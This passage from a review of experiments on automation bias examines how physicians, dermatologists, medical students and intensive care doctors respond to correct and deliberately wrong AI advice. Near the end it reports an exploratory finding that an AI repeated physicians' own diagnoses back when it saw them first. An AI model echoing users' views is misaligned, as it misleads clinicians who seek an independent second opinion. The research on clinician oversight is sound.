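The AI's classification looks right, but the first group did better only because the doctor treated more of its members. To discover the error, she would have to compare recovery among treated patients only, about 70% of whom recover in each group.

In the second experiment, about 70% of patients in each group recovered however many the physician treated, so the overall recovery rate could not have misled her. But she would still have seen about 16 recoveries after treatment in the "highly sensitive" group and only 8 in the other. A physician who remembers these successes without asking how many patients would have recovered anyway will conclude that the drug works, and that it works best in the group where the AI predicted it would. Psychologists call this a causal illusion, and it is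 most likely when people use a treatment often and most patients would recover without it.

Seeing how untreated patients fare could correct this impression, but a physician who follows the labels leaves few patients untreated in the "highly sensitive" group, where she most needs the comparison. At the average rates, she would leave only about seven of them untreated. If she treated everyone in the group, she would learn nothing about how those patients fared without the drug.

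The physicians' ratings fit this account. Those who gave more doses to "low sensitivity" patients also rated the drug as more effective for them, with correlations of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. In the "highly sensitive" group, the correlation was weaker (0.23) in the second experiment and not statistically significant in the first. Vinas and colleagues note that correlations cannot establish causation. Physicians who already believed the drug worked would also have prescribed more of it.

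### How serious the physicians' mistake was

Some physicians in the second experiment may have taken "effectiveness" to mean how often patients recovered after taking the drug. The correct answer would then be 70 in both experiments, close to the average ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, so the physicians may have misjudged the drug less than a comparison with zero suggests. This reading does not explain why they rated the drug about 20 points lower for "low sensitivity" patients. The evidence that the labels misled them is therefore stronger than the evidence that they misjudged the drug itself.

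Vinas and colleagues also consider whether following the labels was reasonable. Hospitals teach physicians to follow validated classifications unless they have a good reason not to, and these physicians knew nothing about the invented disease that would have given them one. Nobody told them whether the system had been tested, and they may have assumed it had. This is a good defence of their early prescriptions but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Still, one physician's 60 patients are a small sample from which to overturn a classification that might rest on thousands.

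The experiments had no group that saw the same labels from a human source, so they do not show that an AI is more persuasive than a person. In an earlier study, Vinas and other researchers found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, without describing the classification as AI-based. That result and the chest X-ray experiment suggest that the physicians might have followed a colleague's false labels just as readily.

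In the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability after finishing the task and completed a 20-item questionnaire on their attitudes to AI in general. Vinas and colleagues had expected the labels to influence enthusiasts more, but neither measure was significantly related to how the physicians prescribed. A study of 105 participants could have missed a modest relationship, but the result gives hospitals little reason to expect sceptical staff to catch the errors. The physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, even though they had just seen 60 patients whose recoveries did not support the labels.

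### Telling clinicians directly when the AI was wrong

Recoveries are indirect feedback, because physicians have to make the right comparison to learn anything about the AI. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave explicit feedback. In their online study, 59 nurses and nine physicians accepted or rejected AI recommendations on 21 written cases. After each case, they learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost ten points depending on their decision.

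The AI was wrong in 11 of the 21 cases, so the participants had many chances to learn that it was unreliable. They still accepted 50% of its wrong recommendations, compared with about 84% of its correct ones, though they reported less trust in the wrong ones.

Feedback of this kind, like a stated accuracy rate, can show clinicians how often an AI errs but not whether its next recommendation is wrong. The study had no group without feedback, so participants might have accepted even more wrong advice if they hadn't been told the answers. Most participants were nurses, whose usual work may involve less diagnosis than the cases required, so the 50% figure may not apply to physicians.

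### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found almost the opposite behaviour. In an online experiment, 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15.5 years' experience, judged 24 images of skin lesions. They rated each lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw a simulated AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and gave it wrong ratings on five randomly chosen images. The dermatologists did not learn which ratings were wrong until the end.

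Küper and colleagues' dermatologists rarely changed their answers. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 10% of cases. When the AI contradicted a correct first answer, they gave that answer up in 14% of cases. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, from about 64% to 65%, although they could have reached 79% by copying the AI every time. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people switched to correct advice much more often (34%) and gave up correct answers somewhat more often (20%).

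The scoring partly explains why wrong advice appears, in those figures, to have moved the dermatologists more than correct advice did. A rating counted as correct only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who first rated a malignant lesion 65 could lose a correct answer by dropping to 58, while one who first rated it 30 had to go above 60 to gain one.

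Küper and colleagues therefore also calculated the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance available:

weight of advice = (second rating − first rating) / (AI's rating − first rating).

For example, a dermatologist who starts at 40, sees an AI rating of 80 and moves to 50 gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.25. On this measure, the dermatologists gave correct advice more weight than wrong advice, and the difference was statistically significant but tiny. They mostly ignored both kinds of advice, with average weights that both round to 0.1.

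Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI relied on it more, although trust explained only about 6% of the variation in reliance. They gained more from its correct advice but also abandoned more of their own correct answers.

### Why the dermatologists behaved differently

Specialist skill is the obvious explanation, since a dermatologist can judge a lesion without help, but nobody could have known anything about the disease that Vinas and colleagues invented. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, only about 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis of a skin lesion, and those who knew more dermatology did better. More experienced dermatologists also relied less on the AI in Küper and colleagues' study.

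But specialists do not always ignore advice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, dermatologists who disagreed with a correct AI classification of a skin lesion switched to it 46% of the time, over four times as often as those in the later experiment. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were also specialists, and they misrated most of the cases on which they received wrong advice. Skill alone cannot explain why Küper and colleagues' dermatologists held on to their wrong answers so firmly. They may have trusted their own judgement more than the AI's.

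The tasks differed in how easily a physician could check the advice. The dermatologists had an image to examine, while the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiment could test the labels only by comparing recoveries across dozens of patients. Intensive care doctors in another experiment rejected most of the unsafe advice, perhaps because they already knew enough to recognise the danger. But having an image to check does not always protect against wrong advice, since the radiologists could examine their mammograms and were still misled.

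Trust-building is a weaker explanation. In Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*, Dratsch and colleagues raise the concern that the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment may have encouraged the radiologists to stop checking. But they did not compare these readers with a group that skipped the first ten cases. Vinas and colleagues did not start with a set of correct suggestions, and their physicians still followed the labels. However, they did not tell the physicians how accurate the AI was, while the dermatologists knew from the start that it would be wrong about one time in five. Vinas and colleagues think their physicians would have taken the recoveries more seriously if the system had carried a label such as "experimental". Other researchers have tested a related idea, warning physicians about AI error.

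Effort probably mattered more than incentives. No patient depended on any of these decisions, and the points in Choudhury and colleagues' study did not stop clinicians from accepting half of the wrong advice. The dermatologists were unpaid volunteers, and one in a hurry could leave the slider where it was, which would look like independence. In the mammography experiment, the quickest option was to accept the category on the screen, so the same lack of effort would look like deference.

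The dermatologists also had to commit to an answer immediately before they saw the AI's, which gave them a reason to stand by their own. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw the AI's label before they made any decision. To separate the effect of this timing from those of skill and effort, researchers would have to give the same clinicians the same advice and vary only when it appears.

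## Chatbot advice on request, after the doctor's own choice, and on constant display

Three experiments each tested a different way of giving doctors a chatbot's advice: when they ask for it, only after they have chosen their own answer, or on screen throughout a consultation. All three used OpenAI models from the GPT-4 generation, which are now out of date, so the chatbots' error rates are a poor guide to current systems. How people respond to a wrong answer has probably changed less.

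### Recommendations that doctors could ignore

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. The physicians could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, a ChatGPT recommendation for each case. For half of them, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, while the others saw the same cases and recommendations with no deliberate errors. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

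*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, an essay by a physician (Bihorac, 2026), describes one of the cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system weakens the muscles. The flawed recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited an electromyogram that was not in the case. A physician could catch the error by recognising the antibodies or by noticing that the electromyogram was made up.

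The researchers registered their marking scheme in advance in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). It rewarded reasoning as well as the final answer, giving physicians points for listing three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed them, their top diagnosis and up to three sensible next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received flawed advice. The adjusted differences below come from the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

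| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If the whole raw difference arose in those three, the flawed advice lowered the reasoning score there by about 23 points. But some of the difference may have arisen in the other three, since a physician who caught one error might have distrusted the good advice on the next case.

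The 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice, because the comparison group received correct advice. Even a physician who ignored ChatGPT completely would probably have scored lower than a colleague who had the right diagnosis on screen. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a third group that worked without AI.

The trial shows that making advice optional did not protect these physicians from wrong advice. The option might protect them even less in practice, because doctors are most likely to consult a chatbot when they are unsure and would struggle to recognise a wrong answer.

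### What the training did not prevent

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026) makes the stronger claim that training and access to standard medical resources made no difference to automation bias.

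As Bihorac notes, the trial cannot show how much the training helped, because both groups had the training and the resources. Untrained physicians might have scored 60% with the flawed advice, which would mean the training helped a great deal, or they might have scored the same 73% as the trained physicians. The researchers' follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different safeguard and also enrolled only AI-trained physicians, 72 in total.

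### Choosing a drug, then choosing again

*Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (Wang, Wei and Xue, 2024) reports a lab-in-the-field experiment on overtreatment, conducted at a medical school in Wuhan, China. The 120 participants were medical students with an average age of 21, who gave answers before and after receiving advice.

Each student answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the question bank for China's medical licensing exam. A typical question described a woman with an overactive thyroid and a heart rate of 160, and asked which of five drugs would be best. Only one drug was correct, but students could choose two, and the researchers counted choosing two as overtreatment. After choosing, the students saw a single drug recommended by ChatGPT, with an explanation, and chose again.

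The researchers divided the students into three groups of 40 and paid each group differently. They also donated to a charity for children with cancer. This donation represented the patient's interest and depended on the student's choice. The amounts below are in yuan per question.

| Student's choice | Flat pay | Progressive pay | Regressive pay | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drug only | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
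| Correct drug and a wrong one | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| One wrong drug | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two wrong drugs | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Progressive pay resembles a system in which doctors earn more by prescribing more. Under regressive pay, a student always earns three-quarters of the donation, so maximising her own earnings also does the most for the patient.

| | Flat pay | Progressive pay | Regressive pay |
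|---|---|---|---|
| Chose two drugs, before advice | 24.3% | 58.1% | 26.0% |
| Chose two drugs, after advice | 16.0% | 42.9% | 9.8% |
| Included the correct drug, before advice | 56.3% | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Included the correct drug, after advice | 77.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Chose only the correct drug, before advice | 41.1% | 24.3% | 48.3% |
| Chose only the correct drug, after advice | 64.3% | 45.3% | 69.1% |

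Advice reduced overtreatment and improved accuracy under every payment scheme. It also closed the gap of about ten points in accuracy between flat and regressive pay. Students on flat pay who saw the advice earned the charity an average of 6.32 yuan per question, more than the 5.45 yuan that students on regressive pay earned without it. On this evidence, a hospital that cannot change how it pays doctors might still gain a good deal from advice.

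Payment still affected students' choices after they saw the advice. Students on progressive pay chose two drugs in 43% of cases, even though ChatGPT had recommended one. Their final answers included the correct drug most often, but this was partly because they had made more guesses.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that overtreatment fell most under regressive pay, by 62%, compared with 34% under flat pay and 26% under progressive pay, and call this a synergistic effect of AI and well-aligned incentives. The evidence for this synergy is weak. In percentage points, overtreatment fell almost as much under progressive pay (15 points) as under regressive pay (16 points), and the difference between regressive and flat pay was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The students on regressive pay were also further along in their studies and scored lower on a test of reflective thinking, so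 pay was not the only difference between the groups.

### When a second drug is the better choice

Choosing two drugs was not always a mistake, even by the experiment's own measure of the patient's interest. If a student thinks her preferred drug has a probability *p* of being correct and her second choice a probability *q*, the expected donations are

one drug: 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 6*p*

two drugs: 6(*p* + *q*).

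Choosing the second drug increases the expected donation whenever *q* is greater than one-third. A student who thinks two drugs are equally likely to be right would earn the charity 5 yuan on average by choosing one and 6 yuan by choosing both. The same threshold applies to her own earnings under regressive pay.

This helps to explain why about a quarter of answers included two drugs even when the extra drug earned the student nothing. Wang and colleagues estimate that money accounted for 57% of the overtreatment under progressive pay, and other causes for 43%. Uncertainty was probably a large part of that 43% in this task, and a recommendation with an explanation reduces uncertainty. The result is less informative about doctors who prescribe an antibiotic because a patient insists, or order a scan for fear of a lawsuit.

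### How rarely the students overruled ChatGPT

In 62% of decisions, the student had already chosen ChatGPT's drug, alone or with another. In the other 38%, ChatGPT recommended a drug the student had not chosen, and the student added it or switched to it about nine times out of ten.

The researchers did not report separately what happened when ChatGPT was wrong, but their figures limit how many errors the students could have rejected. ChatGPT had answered about 74% of the questions correctly in the researchers' test on the exam bank. If it did equally well on these 20 questions, 26 of every 100 recommendations would have been wrong. The students left the recommended drug out of only 3.5 of every 100 final answers, so they would have prescribed at least 22 of those 26 wrong recommendations.

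Not all 22 are cases of deference, because the figure measures agreement with the advice. The students would have chosen some of the wrong drugs anyway, and in other cases they may have kept the correct drug alongside the wrong one. Still, making their own choice first did little to help these students resist the advice.

Better students appeared less willing to adopt the advice, but this may be an artefact of the measure. It counted only changes of answer, so it missed students who had already chosen ChatGPT's drug. On a broader measure that also counted students who kept an answer that agreed with ChatGPT, ability made no significant difference.

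The experiment also had no group that made a second attempt without advice. Some students might have corrected themselves when they reread the question, although this is unlikely to explain a 21-point rise in accuracy under flat pay.

### Doctors who answered first

Qualified doctors may hold on to their first answers more firmly than students. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot advice given after the doctor's own answer. It involved 46 physicians working in dermatology, nearly all of whom had finished specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw a language model's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and then gave a final answer.

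The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

The citations had a strong association with both kinds of change:

| | Physician judged that a citation supported the AI | Physician judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
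| Adopted the AI's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians were therefore very good at rejecting wrong answers that seemed unsupported, but poor at rejecting those that seemed supported. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, however, so it is unclear whether the citations persuaded the physicians. They told the physicians to judge the citations separately from the answer, but physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously.

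The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment also answered before seeing the advice, and they adopted correct advice only 10% of the time. They may have been harder to persuade because they saw only a numerical rating, while Chanda and colleagues' physicians had to study an answer and its sources before they could continue.

### An assistant that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested software that gives advice without being asked. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model and drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. The doctors could ask questions and request simple examinations, but not scans or laboratory tests.

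In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider, updating the display as the consultation went on. In the other 120, the doctors had no AI. Doctors could not look anything up in either condition, so the experiment measures the assistant's benefit over memory alone. A doctor with a reference book or search engine might have gained less from it. One of the three authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

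At the end of each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. The correct one was among them in 75% of assisted consultations and 65% of unassisted ones. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The assistant had a less certain effect on doctors' top diagnosis, which was correct in 56% of assisted consultations and 51% of unassisted ones. A correct diagnosis in second or third place is still useful, because the doctor may order the test that confirms it.

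### When the assistant was wrong

The software also produced suggestions during the unassisted consultations, but the doctors could not see them. This gave the researchers a baseline for how often the doctors and the software agreed by coincidence.

| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: doctor's first diagnosis matched it | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| AI right: doctor's first diagnosis matched it | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

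Doctors who could not see the wrong suggestions made the same mistakes 40% of the time, which corresponds to about 21 of 51 diagnoses. Seeing the suggestions therefore accounts for roughly eight extra wrong diagnoses, or about 16 percentage points.

Even those eight are uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 17.0 points had a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8. In 51 consultations, that is a range from about one fewer wrong diagnosis to 19 more. The data are compatible with no harm, but also with wrong suggestions changing more than a third of first diagnoses. The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.09), mostly because there were few consultations. The experiment would have needed roughly 140 consultations with wrong suggestions in each condition, almost three times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 16 points.

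Seeing the AI's suggestions raised doctors' agreement with them by about 18 points when the AI was right and 16 when it was wrong. Doctors agreed with right suggestions more often than wrong ones, by 25 points when the suggestions were visible and 24 when they were hidden. Seeing the suggestions thus seems to have made doctors more likely to agree with the AI, but no better at telling its good suggestions from its bad ones. They still benefited overall, because the AI was right in more than 60% of consultations.

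The published totals also suggest that the AI's wrong suggestions led doctors away from correct diagnoses. With the assistant, doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 79 consultations, and in 73 of these they agreed with a correct suggestion. That leaves six correct first diagnoses in the 51 consultations where the AI was wrong. For the unassisted consultations, the same subtraction leaves 14 correct first diagnoses in 47 consultations. The researchers did not plan this comparison, and it ignores differences between doctors and cases, so it is more a reason for a larger experiment than a finding.

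Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the assistant helped most with hard cases. It raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and slightly reduced it in the easiest quarter. They warn that this pattern may be partly an artifact of how they classified cases. They counted a case as hard if unassisted doctors did badly on it, but only about three unassisted doctors saw each case. If those three happened to do worse than usual, the case would count as hard and the assistant would seem more helpful than it was.

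The assistant lengthened consultations by an average of 35 seconds, or 10.7%, but the doctors rated their satisfaction with it 4.46 out of 5 and its usefulness 4.38. High ratings are weak evidence of safety, because a doctor who adopts a wrong diagnosis without noticing has no reason to rate the assistant poorly.

### Whether it matters who goes first

The experiments in Pakistan and Wuhan suggest that wrong advice can mislead physicians even when they can ignore it or have already made a choice. But the experiments in Pakistan, Wuhan and Madrid do not show which arrangement is safest, because they made different comparisons. The comparison was with correct advice in Pakistan, the student's own earlier choice in Wuhan, and no advice in Madrid. The tasks also differed, since the students chose from five printed options while the family doctors had to think of a diagnosis during a conversation.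 Even people who answered before seeing the advice differed in how often they changed their answers. The Wuhan students nearly always did and Küper and colleagues' dermatologists rarely did, so timing cannot explain the difference.

A fairer test keeps the task the same and changes only whether the AI or the physician gives the first opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of physicians working with an AI on written cases. Bihorac reports that reasoning scores for 70 physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These averages do not show how often physicians caught the AI's mistakes.

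The order did appear to affect the AI. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's list first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A physician who enters her own diagnoses before asking for a second opinion may therefore have them repeated back to her. This could not have happened in Wuhan, where the researchers had generated ChatGPT's advice in advance. Bihorac suggests that hospitals test a diagnostic tool by having the physician and the AI each record an impression before either receives the other's.

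Separate first impressions would reveal disagreements, but the physician would still have to resolve them. In another experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds with the help of an AI that became less reliable as the session went on. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

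## Intensive care doctors given unsafe treatment advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a lab-in-the-field experiment run at Imperial College London with 38 intensive care doctors, about half of whom had at least five years' experience in intensive care. In a simulated intensive care room, the doctors chose an answer before seeing the advice, as the Wuhan students had. They rejected most of the dangerous advice they saw, whereas choosing first did little to protect the students from wrong advice.

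The simulated patients had sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). Too little treatment can leave the organs without enough blood, but too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can push blood pressure dangerously high. Nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient, so an AI could be useful, but its advice is hard to judge as right or wrong.

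### Six patients and a sceptical nurse

Each doctor saw six patients in turn. The room held a mannequin they could examine, a monitor showing vital signs, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave standard answers to questions. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses and had no time limit.

After assessing a patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves). A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor chose doses again and could again ask for help. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the system if it were about to give the patient the recommended doses automatically. This resembles Level II autonomy in the American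 billing codes, where software goes ahead unless a physician stops it.

The researchers, not a real AI, wrote all the recommendations, which were safe for four of each doctor's patients and unsafe for two. The first recommendation was always safe, so that doctors would begin with some trust in the system. The briefing described the AI as successful on past patient records but untested on new patients.

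For one of the two patients with unsafe advice, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. If the doctor had stopped the AI, the nurse said the AI had seen thousands more patients than the doctor had, and asked what the point of new technology was if nobody used it and what would happen if the family found out. If the doctor had allowed the advice, the nurse argued against it.

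### What made a dose unsafe

The researchers defined unsafe advice as extreme underdosing or overdosing. One patient, a 33-year-old woman with infected, leaking heart valves and fluid in her lungs, was receiving a low dose of noradrenaline. The safe advice was to halve her dose, while the unsafe advice was to raise it almost twelvefold and add a large volume of fluid. For a man recovering from bowel surgery who depended on a high dose of noradrenaline, the unsafe advice was to stop the drug.

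The definition came from earlier work on the AI Clinician, a system that learned to recommend these two treatments from hospital records. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, had described four hazards:

- giving little or no fluid and no vasopressor to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
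- giving no fluid to a patient whose blood pressure and central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart) are both low
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient who already has too much

These rules are imperfect. In the hospital records, doctors gave patients with very low blood pressure little or no fluid and no vasopressor 54% of the time, perhaps because some of those patients were otherwise fairly well. The simulation used clearer cases, and doctors who tried out the scenarios beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

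### Two kinds of mistake

The published abstract gives rejection rates of 92% for unsafe advice and 29% for safe advice. These rates are not directly comparable, because only the 92% includes recommendations that doctors would have let through but wanted a senior opinion on. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The numbers of recommendations below are calculated from those percentages.

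| | Unsafe advice (76 recommendations) | Safe advice (152 recommendations) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 63 (83%) | 44 (29%) |
| Doctor would let it through | 13 (17%) | 108 (71%) |

The doctors therefore missed 13 dangerous recommendations and stopped 44 safe ones. The 92% figure, unlike the 29% figure, includes requests for help. Doctors asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so including those requests would raise the 29% to somewhere between 36% and 65%.

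The researchers' 2023 preprint gives the same three rates. The rise from 83% to 92% was statistically significant in the preprint (*p* = 0.027) but not in the published version, where the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.08).

The intensive care doctors let through 71% of safe advice and 17% of unsafe advice, a gap of 54 points. Their high rejection rate for unsafe advice wouldn't by itself show good oversight, because a doctor who stopped everything would score 100%. The gap was 25 points for the Madrid family doctors who could see their assistant's suggestions, but the comparison is rough, since a doctor can let a dose through without agreeing with it. In signal detection terms, the intensive care doctors' discrimination (d′) was about 1.5, and their response bias (c) was about 0.2, a slight tendency to reject.

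Doctors in the simulation stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which would matter more in a hospital, where most advice would be safe. The original AI Clinician recommended one of the four hazardous decisions at about 2% of the points in the records. If doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, along with about 284 of the 980 safe ones. Only about one in 18 of these interruptions would prevent a dangerous dose. Doctors who saw so few dangerous recommendations might also become less vigilant.

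The harm from the 284 interruptions would depend on what the doctor does next. A patient whose doctor stops a safe dose gets the doctor's own dose, which may be just as good. The doctors in the simulation prescribed widely different doses when given identical information, so some may have had sound reasons to object to a dose the researchers considered safe. But if the AI's doses were better than the doctors', each interruption would deprive the patient of some of the benefit.

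### Unsafe advice that still changed the dose

Doctors could stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it. They changed at least one of their own doses in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's doses. Noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. For scale, the safe dose for one patient was 0.09.

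The shift was larger partly because the unsafe doses were further from the doctors' initial prescriptions. Festor and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice, which adjusts for that distance, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. So a doctor could recognise that a dose was dangerous, refuse to let the system give it, and still move their own prescription towards it.

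A yes-or-no question about whether doctors followed the AI's advice misses cases where they followed only part of it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, an earlier study of 24 intensive care clinicians using real AI Clinician recommendations, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) found that some ignored the AI, some relied on it, and others "negotiated" by following one part of a recommendation and adjusting or delaying another. For example, a doctor might accept the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor.

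### Senior colleagues and the nurse

Requests for a senior or second opinion rose from 40% before the doctors saw any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. The rate after safe advice was 36%, not significantly different from the initial 40%. Junior doctors asked more often than senior doctors (70% compared with 28%; the preprint had 65% and 25%). Doctors whose doses moved most towards unsafe advice also tended to ask for help, so a second opinion could catch some of the influence that the question about stopping the AI missed.

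The 92% figure is based on the assumption that the senior colleague would reject the advice. Festor and colleagues consider this very likely, and it probably is with doses this extreme. But no senior colleague came to the simulated bedside, and on a real night shift one might be busy with another patient or might also defer to the AI.

The nurse's arguments changed the decisions of only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, who switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to allowing it. None of the doctors who had initially allowed an unsafe recommendation changed their minds. Probably only a handful of doctors were in that position, so this is weak evidence about whether a colleague's objection can protect a patient, but it suggests that hospitals should not assume it will.

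### Where the doctors looked

The eye-tracking glasses worked properly for only 19 of the 38 doctors, who were less senior than the full group. After the AI's advice appeared, these doctors fixed their gaze on its screen about 960 times per unsafe case, 37% more than the roughly 700 times per safe case. They noticed something odd about the advice, but they did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient to work out what was wrong.

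The doctors may not have needed to look at the chart again, because they had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, and a recommendation of twelve times the current dose would look wrong immediately. This way of catching errors is quick, but it depends on the doctor having understood the patient correctly the first time.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the same 19 doctors in more detail to see whether the explanations helped them. All four explanations appeared at once, in different corners of the screen:

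- a sentence on how much better the AI rated its recommended doses than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five pieces of patient data that had most influenced the recommendation
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI's training

The average number of fixations on an explanation was 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. Doctors might study explanations more closely when advice looks wrong if the explanations help them catch errors, but this difference could be due to chance. With only 19 doctors, the study could also easily have missed a real increase. The doctors rated the explanations as useful overall, at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings for each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

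Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not clearly protect doctors from unsafe advice, but the study's design gave them little chance to. For each patient, the researchers showed the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe doses, so nothing in them indicated that the unsafe dose was wrong. Unlike some other experiments, the study also had no group without explanations. It therefore shows that doctors can reject extreme advice without giving explanations much extra attention, but not whether more informative explanations would have helped with the 13 unsafe recommendations they missed.

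### Why the doctors caught more errors than radiologists

In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in only 45.5% of cases with a wrong suggestion. The intensive care doctors' figure was much higher, at 83%, but their task was easier. They only had to recognise that a dose was dangerous, while a radiologist who rejected a wrong category still had to choose the right one. Several other differences between the experiments could also have helped the intensive care doctors.

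The most convincing explanation is that the doses were extreme. Few doctors would mistake a twelvefold increase in noradrenaline for a fine adjustment, whereas mammograms in adjacent categories can look much alike. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check, and these outputs were easy to check against the patient's current treatment. Festor et al. and Nagendran et al. both acknowledge that less extreme errors might have produced less impressive results. *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings*, from Ohio State University, describes an experiment with nursing students and nurses. The researchers then recommended testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI performance, but the Imperial simulation included no deliberately mediocre advice.

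Specialist knowledge must have helped somewhat, since a doctor who had never used noradrenaline could not have judged the dose. But the radiologists were also specialists, and the junior intensive care doctors stopped unsafe advice about as often as the senior ones. Basic training seems to have been enough to catch these errors, which again suggests that they were easy to spot.

The doctors had already chosen a dose, which they could compare with the AI's. If they relied mainly on this comparison, doctors whose own first doses were unusual should have been worse at spotting unsafe advice. Those who missed unsafe advice most often had started further from the average dose, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The Wuhan students also showed that a prior decision is not enough by itself.

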